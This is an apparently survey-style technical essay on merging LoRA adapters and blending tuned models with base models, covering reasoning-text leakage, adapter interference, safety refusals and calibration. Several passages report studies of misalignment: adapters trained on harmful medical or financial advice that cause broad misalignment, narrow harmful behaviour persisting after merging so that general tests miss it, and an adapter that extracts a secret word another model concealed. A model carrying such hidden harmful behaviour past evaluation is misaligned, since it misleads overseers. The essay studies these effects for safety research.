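A developer can change a student after training by adding other adapters to it. Each adapter may add a skill, but nobody trained the combined model, so a habit that one adapter suppressed may return. Kim, Jung and colleagues deliberately brought hesitation back by grafting part of one student's adapter into another. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, reports that suppressed behavior can also return by accident. An adapter trained on instructions stopped a Qwen3 model from writing out its reasoning, but mixing in an adapter trained on medical text made the reasoning text reappear.

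### The medical and instruction adapters

Zou trained both adapters on Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, at rank 16 in all the attention and feedforward matrices. The medical adapter learned to continue medical text, as in pretraining, and the instruction adapter learned from prompts with answers. Both datasets came from MedicalGPT, a public code repository. No teacher with a known habit was involved, so the experiment concerns what combining adapters does to a behaviour, whatever its origin. The combined weights are

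$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{medical}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{instruction}},$$

with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

The tests used three system prompts. The plain one says only that the model is a helpful assistant. The soft one adds that it should give the final answer without showing its reasoning. The strict one prohibits reasoning, names the tags that Qwen3 puts around it, and warns that any visible reasoning counts as a failure.

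Leakage is the share of responses that contain at least one marker of reasoning, such as the reasoning tags or phrases like "Step 1:", "Thought:" and "let's think". Zou separately counts strict failures, which are responses that break the strict prompt's format rules.

According to Zou, the models wrote more markers as $\alpha$ rose, even under the strict prompt. They also followed instructions less well, while their medical knowledge stayed the same or improved. A second pair of adapters showed the same trend.

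### What the 3- to 15-fold rise compares

The paper's main result is a 3- to 15-fold rise in leakage when the adapters are combined. This ratio is the leakage at $\alpha = 1$ divided by the leakage of the instruction adapter alone. But the instruction adapter has a weight of zero at $\alpha = 1$, so the ratio compares the medical adapter alone with the instruction adapter alone rather than measuring a mixture. The paper's tables give no leakage rate for any mixture. The paper also says that the rise held across eight model families, but the table it cites covers models without adapters.

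Even a steady rise with $\alpha$ might come only from weakening the instruction adapter, which is a simpler explanation than a conflict between the adapters. Raising the medical adapter's weight lowers the instruction adapter's weight by the same amount, and Qwen3 models write out their reasoning by default. Two more series of models would distinguish the two explanations. One would weaken the instruction adapter without adding the medical one, and the other would add the medical adapter while keeping the instruction adapter at full strength. Only a rise in the second series would show that the medical adapter interferes.

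The results for models without adapters show how much the prompt matters. The ranges cover three ways of sampling the responses, in percent.

| Model without adapters | Markers, plain prompt | Markers, soft prompt | Markers, strict prompt | Strict failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B | 98–99 | 1–2 | 64–72 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1's 8B student | 95–97 | 84–89 | 85–91 | 86–92 |
| Llama, 8B | 9–14 | 1–2 | 0–2 | 32–42 |

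Qwen3-8B wrote about 50 times as many responses with markers under the strict prompt as under the soft one. This ratio is much larger than the one Zou reports for the adapters, and it came from changing only the prompt's wording. The strict prompt names the reasoning tags to forbid them, which may have prompted the model to write them. Llama broke the strict format in about a third or more of its responses while writing almost no markers, so a response can fail the strict format without containing any reasoning text.

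Markers are also a poor measure of reasoning. A first-aid answer that begins "Step 1: clean the wound" counts as leakage, as does an offer to explain a treatment "step by step". A model can reason at length without using any listed phrase. Zou acknowledges that the MedicalGPT data may contain such markers, so the adapters may have learned them in training.

### The last layers

Zou compared models' activations under the plain and strict prompts to find where in the network the behaviour arises. The activations were almost identical in the early layers, with a similarity above 0.98 (1 means the same geometry), but diverged in the last 6 to 10 layers. Most of the difference there lay along one direction, and a linear classifier could predict from the activations whether the model would write markers.

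This compares two prompts, not a merged model with its parts. The last layers prepare the next token, and the prompts call for different opening words, so one would expect a late divergence anyway. The divergence doesn't show that the two adapters conflict in those layers.

Zou then intervened on the logits, the scores that a model turns into a probability for each token. Let $z$ be the list of logits and $u$ a direction of length 1 that captures the main difference between logits with and without reasoning. The intervention is

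$$z' = z - \gamma\,(u^\top z)\,u.$$

In DeepSeek-R1's 8B student, strict failures fell from over 80% to under 35% as the strength $\gamma$ increased. The effect was much smaller in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely wrote markers in the first place.

The formula implies that $u^\top z' = (1-\gamma)\,u^\top z$. A strength of 1 removes the component along $u$. The highest strength in the main test, 5, goes beyond suppression, reversing the component and making it four times as large. The intervention changes word scores after the last layer, so it will tend to make marker words less likely whatever produced them. It can be used to control this distilled model's output, but the test apparently involved no adapters, and it can't show why combining them would bring markers back.

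In a related test that is more relevant to biases, Zou built another direction from right and wrong answers, without using markers, and applied it to R1's 7B student. On MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy rose from 35.6% to 54.6%, compared with 38.6% for a random direction of the same strength. On medical exam questions, it rose only from 33.2% to 37.2%. The intervention also spread the model's probability more evenly over the options, so it may have worked partly by correcting a preference for certain answer letters.

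### How two weight changes interact

A small example shows what real interference would look like. Suppose part of a layer computes a score from two inputs, and the model writes reasoning text when the score exceeds 3. The base model's weights are zero. Adapter A adds the weights (2, 1) and adapter B adds (2, −1).

| Input | A alone | B alone | A + B | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
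| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Merging the same two adapters can strengthen one behaviour and erase another. For the input (1, 0), the adapters reinforce each other, and their sum crosses the threshold although neither adapter crosses it alone. For the input (0, 1), they cancel, so the merged model loses whatever each adapter did on that input.

Halving both weights prevents the first problem. Within a single layer, a mixture whose weights add up to 1 always gives a score between the two adapters' scores, so Zou's mixtures couldn't produce a new behaviour this way.

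Adapters could interfere with each other across two layers. Suppose one layer passes on a signal with strength $w_1$ and a later layer with strength $w_2$, so the output is proportional to $w_1 w_2$. Both strengths are zero in the base model. If adapter A raises $w_1$ to 1 and adapter B raises $w_2$ to 1, each adapter alone still gives zero output, but a mixture with weight $\alpha$ on A and $1-\alpha$ on B gives $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.25 for equal weights. The clearest evidence of interference would therefore be more leakage at a middle value of $\alpha$ than with either adapter alone. Zou describes the loss of performance as non-monotonic, which could fit this pattern, but readers can't check without leakage rates for the mixtures.

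Several measurements can help predict such problems. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* compares the directions of two weight changes. As a rule of thumb, merging risks exaggerating a shared effect when their cosine similarity is above 0.7, and risks cancellation when it is below −0.2. Even nearly perpendicular changes can interfere if one adapter alters the activations that the other receives, as in the two-layer example. The similarity between Zou's adapters was mostly low but rose towards the later layers. The medical changes were consistently larger than the instruction changes, so equal merging weights did not give the two adapters equal influence.

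Combining adapters is safe under some conditions. Xu, Min and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* that when the examples for different tasks are nearly perpendicular, a suitably regularised merged classifier still correctly classifies every task's training examples. Each adapter's change then has little effect on the outputs for other tasks' inputs. But the proof covers only a classifier with a single linear layer, so it doesn't address interactions between layers.

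Real adapters do contain parts that work only together. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied an adapter that lets a model answer questions about another model's activations. Its developers trained it on two tasks at once, and in 23.7% of attempts it could also extract a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal. Zhou and Rodolà split the adapter's weight change into two parts and tested each separately. The part closest to a weighted sum of two single-task adapters scored 9.7%, and the remainder scored 0%, so the full adapter scored higher than the two parts' separate scores added together.

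However, this ability did not appear when the researchers combined the single-task adapters. Neither adapter scored above 9.5% alone, and the best mixture reached 12.6%. Neither had learned the missing part of the behaviour, although combining adapters can in principle produce a new behaviour.

### Traits that both adapters share

The same paper has a more direct result on whether a trait survives mixing. Models trained on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as dangerous medical tips, often give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. Zhou and Rodolà mixed adapters that had this broad misalignment with either a harmless adapter or another misaligned one, trained on risky financial advice. In each comparison with a harmless adapter, they matched the sizes of the weight changes. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained.

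| Model and partner | Partner's share 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 83% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | 78% | 37% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner | 77% | 19% | 1% |

Two students of the same biased teacher would presumably resemble the misaligned pairs, so combining their adapters would not average out the bias, even if they had learned different skills. Mixing a biased adapter with an unrelated one might remove more of the bias than the proportions suggest, since halving the weight of a misaligned adapter removed almost all of the misalignment. If the instruction adapter in Zou's experiment behaves similarly, a moderate cut in its weight could undo most of its effect on reasoning text.

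The narrow behaviour lasted longer than the broad misalignment. When the harmless partner's share was 40%, the Qwen adapter trained on medical advice kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Anyone who tested that model only with general questions would probably conclude it was nearly safe. The narrow behaviour also lasted longer when the researchers mixed in random weights or only scaled the adapter down, so the difference doesn't depend on what the partner was trained on.

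The merging method also affects how much misalignment remains. With a 10% share for the harmless adapter, ordinary weighted addition preserved 85% of the broad misalignment in Qwen, while TIES, which drops small changes and resolves opposite signs, preserved 48%. In a test without matched sizes, one adapter trained for document retrieval eliminated both the broad and the narrow behaviour at a 10% share. These figures come from eight questions for each kind of behaviour, asked many times and judged by a language model. A human rater agreed with the model on 90% of a small sample.

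### Checking adapters before combining them

Before asking whether two adapters interfere, a developer should check that each one works. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) proposes two checks for adapters downloaded from public collections. The adapter's settings file must name the exact base model the developer is using, and the total size of the weight change must exceed a small threshold.

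Of 80 adapters that the researchers drew at random from search results for two base models, only 6 passed. The most common problem was that an adapter had been made for another version of the model, and it may work well on that version.

Four adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed, covering mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. Adding all four at full weight lowered accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 70.7% to 60.3%, and on HumanEval, a programming test, from 62.8% to 44.5%. Adding them at half weight left GSM8K at 70.5%, but HumanEval still fell to 56.1%.

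Aharon and colleagues describe these losses as interference, but their tests of each adapter alone suggest that the losses on GSM8K simply add up. The general-language adapter lowered the score by 5.3 percentage points, the mathematics adapter by 4.7 and the code adapter by 2.2, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. These changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, and the merged model lost 10.4. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so such a close match is partly luck, but there is no sign that combining the adapters did extra damage. In a similar test on a Mistral model, two adapters together lowered the score by 5.1 points, about half of what their separate results would predict.

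Testing each adapter separately is just as necessary for biases. If a merged model shows more anchoring than its base, one of the adapters may have produced that much anchoring on its own before the merge. The two checks alone wouldn't reveal this, because a biased adapter would pass both if it was made for the right base and had a normal size.

### Adapters on a different version of the base

One adapter that failed the audit was listed for Llama-3.1, but its settings file named Llama-3 as the base model. When the researchers added it to the four sound adapters, GSM8K accuracy fell from 61.5% (the four-adapter score in a rerun) to 38.1%. They attribute the drop to the wrong base model. However, the adapter's weight change was also almost three times as large as the largest among the sound adapters, and they did not test it on Llama-3, where it might have done just as much damage.

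The mismatch was hard to notice from the model's behaviour because, on ten short prompts, the adapter changed next-word probabilities by an amount within the range seen with sound adapters. By contrast, an adapter that failed because its weight change was close to zero had almost no effect on GSM8K when added to the others.

*ReLoRA* makes a more controlled comparison by attaching one adapter to several updated versions of its original base. Every updated model performed worse with the old adapter than the original base had. But both studies measured task performance, which doesn't show what happens to a bias. The bias could weaken along with the skill, or it could outlast other things the adapter had learned, as the narrow bad advice did in the mixing experiments.

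### Diluted refusals and subtracted weights

Safety training might fade in a mixture, as misalignment does. In *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, averaging five adapters preserved 58% of the safety adapter's benefit, compared with 80% for instruction following. These numbers come from a simulator and pilot runs, so they only illustrate the concern.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, measured refusals in real models, where fine-tuning caused the damage before any adapters were combined. They trained four chat models on GSM8K and compared ways of restoring safety. An earlier method, RESTA, subtracts the weight difference that makes a model unsafe. Their method trains a separate safety adapter on up to 2,500 examples of harmful requests with safe responses. It mixes this adapter in only at layers where fine-tuning moved away from the direction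 that separates the chat model from its base. Each cell gives GSM8K accuracy, then the share of harmful responses to a set of dangerous requests, both in percent.

| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | Unsafe difference subtracted | Safety adapter mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7, 5.0 | 27.4, 27.8 | 24.9, 7.5 | 27.0, 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8, 11.3 | 78.2, 28.3 | 74.2, 11.9 | 78.5, 8.8 |
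| Qwen2-7B | 58.4, 18.2 | 70.1, 25.3 | 60.7, 18.8 | 72.9, 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6, 14.2 | 77.0, 22.1 | 56.3, 18.3 | 78.4, 10.1 |

Mixing in the safety adapter made all four models much safer and either kept nearly all of their gain in mathematics or increased it. So combining adapters can restore refusals or weaken them, depending on what the second adapter has learned.

Subtraction also reduced harmful responses, but in three of the four models it erased 80 to 92% of the gain in mathematics. On both measures, those models ended up close to where they had been before fine-tuning. The subtraction may therefore have partly undone the fine-tuning in general, instead of removing something specific to safety. Scaling the fine-tuning down by a similar amount would be a useful comparison.

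The same idea could apply to a reasoning bias. A developer would train one student on a biased teacher's outputs and another on a matched neutral teacher's, then subtract the difference between their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \mu\,(\theta_{\text{biased}} - \theta_{\text{neutral}}).$$

If $\theta$ is the biased student and $\mu = 1$, the result is the neutral student, which is not evidence that the method works. The method is useful only if the difference also reduces the bias in another student trained on different data. That is uncertain, because the difference includes everything else that varied between the two training runs.

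A negative weight can help even when an adapter was not designed for one. When Aharon and colleagues searched for the best weight for each of their four adapters, the mathematics adapter did best at −0.5, so an adapter's name is evidently not a reliable way to tell whether adding or subtracting it will help. The resulting model scored 67.2% on GSM8K, better than the 60.3% from adding all four adapters but worse than the 70.7% with none.

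### Following a reasoning bias into a merged model

None of these sources traces a named reasoning bias, such as anchoring, from a teacher into a student's adapter and then into a merged model. The closest evidence is from Gupta and colleagues, who trained adapters that made models less likely to follow misleading hints. Folding these adapters into the base weights usually changed how often the models followed hints by less than 2 percentage points. The exception was a method based on reinforcement learning, which makes small, widely spread changes to the weights that are easily lost to rounding. In Gemma, folding in the adapter trained with this method raised the rate of hint-following by 3.3 points for the kind of hint used in training and 5.9 points for other kinds.

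The researchers also froze the trained adapter, added a second one of rank 16, and trained the new adapter for 125 steps on ordinary instructions. Hint-following rose again, and the four methods lost 19 to 45% of their improvement in Gemma. But hint-following also rose in the original model, and after the researchers subtracted that increase, the remainder was no larger than the variation between training seeds. The ordinary instructions probably made the model more likely to follow hints in general, whether or not it had learned to resist them. The new adapter was also trained with the first one in place and could adjust to it, which isn't possible when separate developers train their adapters independently.

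## Blending a tuned model with its base model to restore calibration

Developers can also reduce a tuned model's overconfidence without further training, by moving its weights part of the way back to those of its base model. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did this by mixing the weights of instruct models with those of their base models. Many of the blends were less overconfident than the instruct model, and some answered multiple-choice questions better than either original model. Merging an adapter at reduced strength produces the same kind of blend, so the method might also help students trained with adapters.

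### The calibration cost of instruction training

Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" for everything developers do to align a model after pretraining. Their main test was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Confidence here is the probability a model assigns to the option it chooses. Each cell lists the base model's figure first, then the instruct model's.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
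|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7%, 37.7% | 0.06, 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6%, 43.1% | 0.06, 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1%, 32.8% | 0.04, 0.47 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4%, 47.8% | 0.04, 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4%, 39.8% | 0.02, 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9%, 29.8% | 0.02, 0.64 |

Accuracy hardly changed in most models, but confidence rose sharply. On the science test GPQA, the Gemma models' mean confidence went from around 40% to over 90%, while the 12B model's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 33.6%.

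*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* attributes poor calibration after alignment to "preference collapse", in which training on human preferences concentrates a model's probability on the preferred response and away from reasonable alternatives. The model may still represent its uncertainty internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a confidence direction taken from a base model's activations could still steer the instruct version's stated confidence.

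The chat format explains only a little of the loss of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six instruct models on MMLU with and without the chat format. Instruction training raised the ECE by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03.

Tuning does not always worsen calibration, though Hu and colleagues call the loss universal. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruct versions on identifying what a user wants, and three of the instruct versions were better calibrated. In one of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066.

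### Interpolating between the two models

Linear interpolation averages the two sets of weights, with $\lambda$ as the instruct model's share and $1-\lambda$ as the base model's. If the weights are arrows from the origin, this average moves along the straight line between their tips, so it is shorter than the originals when they are equally long and point in different directions. Spherical interpolation follows an arc instead, which preserves the length. With $\Omega$ for the angle between the arrows,

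$$\theta(\lambda) = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{instruct}}.$$

Spherical and linear interpolation give nearly the same blend when the angle is small. At 10 degrees, spherical interpolation weights each model by 0.502 at the midpoint, compared with 0.5 for linear. Halfway between the two Gemma-3-12B models, the ECE was 0.265 with spherical interpolation and 0.266 with linear, and the accuracies were equally close.

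The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B along the spherical path. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. The mathematics problems come from the hardest level of a competition set. ToxiGen is a hate-speech test on which a higher score means a safer model.

| Instruct share $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | Mathematics | ToxiGen |
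|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.2 | 43.9% | 0.125 | 26.6% | 26.6% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% | 38.8% | 43.3 |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 0.311 | 48.2% | 46.8% | 45.9 |
| 0.8 | 42.1% | 0.395 | 67.1% | 52.9% | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

Accuracy on MMLU-Pro peaks at $\lambda = 0.4$, about 2 points above the base model and 4 above the instruct model. At that point, blending has reversed 62% of the increase in ECE caused by instruction training. A blend that is 60% base model would reverse 60% if ECE changed in proportion to the mix, so only the accuracy gain is unexpected.

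Hu and colleagues suggest that instruction training pushes a model into a narrow region of low loss, and that blending moves it back towards a broader one where models are better calibrated. They did not test this, and they say they have no formal theory of why blends can beat both originals. A simpler account starts from the logits, the scores behind the probabilities. If they change roughly in proportion to $\lambda$, the blend's probabilities are

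$$p_\lambda \propto p_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\lambda}\; p_{\text{instruct}}^{\,\lambda}.$$

Suppose the base model gives 60% to option A on a two-option question, and the instruct model gives it 95%. If blending the weights equally averages the models' logits, the blend gives A 84%. If the instruct model instead gives 95% to B, the blend gives B only 78%. Confidence therefore falls further where the models disagree. The blend can also be more accurate than either model if they make different mistakes, as can happen when averaging the predictions of two separate models. However, the assumption about logits may not hold over such a large change in weights.

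Blending also restores some variety. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of people's answers to a question, the best blend scored 20.4, against 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the instruct model. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) similarly found that interpolating a reasoning model with its earlier weights let it solve more AIME problems when it had several attempts at each.

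### A suspicious jump at the end of the path

The most impressive results come from Llama-3.1-8B. On BBH, a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks, a blend with $\lambda = 0.9$ scored 51.0% with an ECE of 0.074, compared with 50.7% and 0.198 for the instruct model. On GPQA, a blend with $\lambda = 0.7$ scored 33.0% with an ECE of 0.065, compared with 29.1% and 0.320 for the instruct model and a score of 31.5% for the base model. The GPQA scores are consistent with a test of 1,192 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the blend's 1.5-point lead over the base model could easily be chance.

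Nearly all of Llama's loss of calibration occurs between $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$. Its ECE on GPQA rises only from 0.058 to 0.080 between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, then jumps to 0.320 at $\lambda = 1$. Its IFEval score also rises sharply over that last interval, from 39.2% to 73.0%.

Gemma-3-12B has a smaller jump in the same place. Its ECE on MMLU-Pro rises by 0.035 from $\lambda = 0.8$ to 0.9 and by 0.103 from 0.9 to 1. Hu and colleagues also extended the path beyond the instruct model, where the ECE rises by only 0.015 from 1 to 1.1. A single steep step exactly where the blends end would be odd for a smooth path. The blends may have run with different settings from the instruct model, such as a different prompt format. If so, blending itself may have done little for Llama's calibration. Producing a model with the merging software at $\lambda = 1$ and testing it in the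 same way as the blends would show whether the settings caused the jump.

The Gemma results are less vulnerable to this problem, because most of the rise in ECE happens gradually among the blends themselves.

### Model size and the best mixing weight

In the Gemma family, blending helped larger models more. The best blend beat the instruct model on MMLU-Pro by about 1 point at 4B and by more than 4 points at 12B and 27B. Accuracy also changed more smoothly with $\lambda$ in the larger models, so the exact value of $\lambda$ mattered less. But in the Qwen2.5 family, the middle-sized model gained the most, with gains of 1.3 points at 1.5B, 5.0 at 3B and 2.8 at 7B.

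Hu and colleagues recommend $\lambda = 0.5$ as a default and report that the best value settles around 0.4 to 0.5 in large models. This holds for the larger Gemma models on MMLU-Pro, but on GPQA the 27B model did best at 0.7. Qwen2.5-3B did best on MMLU-Pro at 0.9. The default has a precedent in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), which introduced this kind of interpolation for image classifiers and found that 0.5 scored within 0.4 points of the best value on average. The trade-off there was between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images. A chat model also has to follow instructions, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ Gemma-3-12B's IFEval score drops from 77.1% to 47.5%.

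### What a blend loses

The accuracy gains don't extend to mathematics or instruction-following, where Gemma-3-12B's scores fall steadily as the base model's share grows. Even the gain on MMLU-Pro may depend on how the researchers ran the test. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the 12B instruct model scores 60.6% on MMLU-Pro, far above the 39.8% that Hu and colleagues measured, most likely because Google DeepMind let the model reason before answering. A blend that scores 44% when it has to answer immediately is probably not more capable than the instruct model in ordinary use.

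For Gemma-3-12B, a light blend is a better compromise. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the blended model keeps nearly all of the instruct model's instruction-following and mathematics ability, but its ECE is still 0.430. Its ToxiGen score also falls from 86.4 to 58.2, and Qwen2.5-7B's falls from 82.8 to 58.1 at the same setting.

A developer can't assume that a blend's safety will lie between that of the tuned model and that of its base model. In Hu and colleagues' results, all the Qwen blends scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, slightly below the base model's 60.3. The blends of both models also tended to score slightly higher than either original on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about hazardous subjects. These differences are only a point or two, but they don't quite support the paper's argument that no blend is less safe than the base model, which anyone can download already.

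Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, is an alternative to blending. Hu and colleagues reject it because it needs labelled examples for each task and can't change which answer a model prefers. But because it leaves the preferred answer unchanged, it also can't lower accuracy, and they don't report how well it would have calibrated their instruct models. Developers can also use both blending and temperature scaling. *DisTaC* (2025), which studied merging models tuned for different tasks, recommends temperature scaling after the merge because its merges worked best when the original models were overconfident.

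### Answer probabilities and stated confidence

If users of a chat model see its confidence at all, they usually see what it states in words, which can be poorly calibrated even in a base model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to give a percentage confidence for each of the four options in every MMLU question. The two columns measure different things, so the most important comparison is between base and instruct models within each column.

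| Model | ECE of answer probabilities: base, instruct | ECE of stated percentages: base, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.066, 0.167 | 0.348, 0.513 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.040, 0.137 | 0.404, 0.676 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.103, 0.245 | 0.521, 0.677 |

Three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that states high confidence in everything scores very badly on this test. Still, if a blend's stated confidence falls between the two models' levels, blending could lower Gemma 3 27B's ECE to 0.52 at best. Hu and colleagues recovered the calibration of the base model's answer probabilities, but these models have no equally good stated confidence to recover.

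Changing the prompt may improve the calibration of stated confidence more than blending does. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruct models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own response than when it appeared in the user's message. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated percentages by 0.18 on average.

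### Whether Gemma's overconfidence came from a teacher

Google DeepMind distilled the Gemma 3 instruct models from a large instruct teacher, then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded helpfulness, correct mathematics and working code, among other things. An overconfident teacher could therefore have caused some of the lost calibration.

The base models were also distilled. During pretraining, they learned from a teacher's probabilities for 256 sampled tokens at each position, and they were very well calibrated, so distillation alone can't explain the later loss of calibration. Later training used a different teacher and different text, and added reinforcement learning.

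The instruct models' mean confidence on MMLU-Pro was 94% at 4B, 93% at 12B and 96% at 27B, even though their accuracy ranged from 30% to 48%. The students may have copied one teacher's certainty regardless of their own ability, but reinforcement learning could also have pushed models of every size towards near-certainty. The report doesn't include the teacher's calibration or any test of the students before reinforcement learning, so nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell how much each contributed. Measuring transmission would require a second set of students, trained identically except with a well-calibrated teacher.

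### Folding in an adapter at reduced strength

An adapter adds a change $D = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to a frozen matrix $W_0$. Interpolating between the original matrix and the adapted one gives

$$(1-\lambda)\,W_0 + \lambda\,(W_0 + D) = W_0 + \lambda D.$$

The adapter doesn't change any other weights, so this holds for the whole model. Linear interpolation is therefore the same as merging the adapter with its strength multiplied by $\lambda$, and a developer can try several strengths without retraining. Spherical interpolation differs slightly, but the Gemma results suggest the difference matters little.

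Several groups have scaled adapters in this way without measuring calibration. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) tried strengths from 0.1 to 1 on questions about oil-well reports and scored how closely the answers matched reference answers. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) trained adapters on chat models for tasks such as coding and medical advice, which made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. Blending the tuned models with the original chat models often reversed most of this safety loss while preserving the new skill, and it also restored instruction-following. Blending had the opposite effect on Gemma because the original model was a base model that had not been trained to refuse requests or follow instructions.

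Adapters can make a model overconfident, as *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) found on multiple-choice questions. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether scaling adapters down helps, in *EpiCaR*. They trained rank-16 adapters on the models' own correct solutions to mathematics problems, then interpolated between the tuned and base models. They measured confidence as the probability that each model assigned to "yes" when asked whether its answer was right.

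In five of the six models, this training changed the ECE by less than 0.03, so there was almost nothing to restore. The exception was Qwen3-4B:

| Adapter strength | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40.7% | 41.8% | 41.6% | 42.3% | 42.6% | 43.2% |
| ECE | 0.093 | 0.102 | 0.143 | 0.191 | 0.240 | 0.273 |

Reducing the adapter's strength to 0.4 recovered 72% of the lost calibration but kept only 37% of the gain in accuracy, and no blend was more accurate than the fully adapted model. Temperature scaling worked better for this adapter. With the adapter at full strength, it lowered the ECE to 0.154, almost as low as at a strength of 0.4, with no loss of accuracy.

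Yeom and colleagues also trained adapters to recognise wrong answers, and one of these shows that blending does not in itself improve calibration. The adapter lowered the ECE of a 3B Llama model from 0.376 to 0.108. Blending at an adapter strength of 0.4 moved the model back towards the base model's worse calibration, raising the ECE to 0.301.

Scaling an adapter trained on an instruct model is therefore unlikely to undo that model's existing overconfidence. At very low strengths, rounding is also more likely to erase the adapter's weight changes when the developer merges them into the model.

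None of these adapters learned from a separate teacher. To test whether scaling removes inherited overconfidence, researchers could train one adapter on an overconfident teacher's outputs and another on those of a matched, well-calibrated teacher, then evaluate both at several strengths. If lowering the strength shrank the confidence gap between the two students faster than it reduced the skill they had learned, merging adapters at reduced strength would be a useful way to reduce overconfidence in distilled students.
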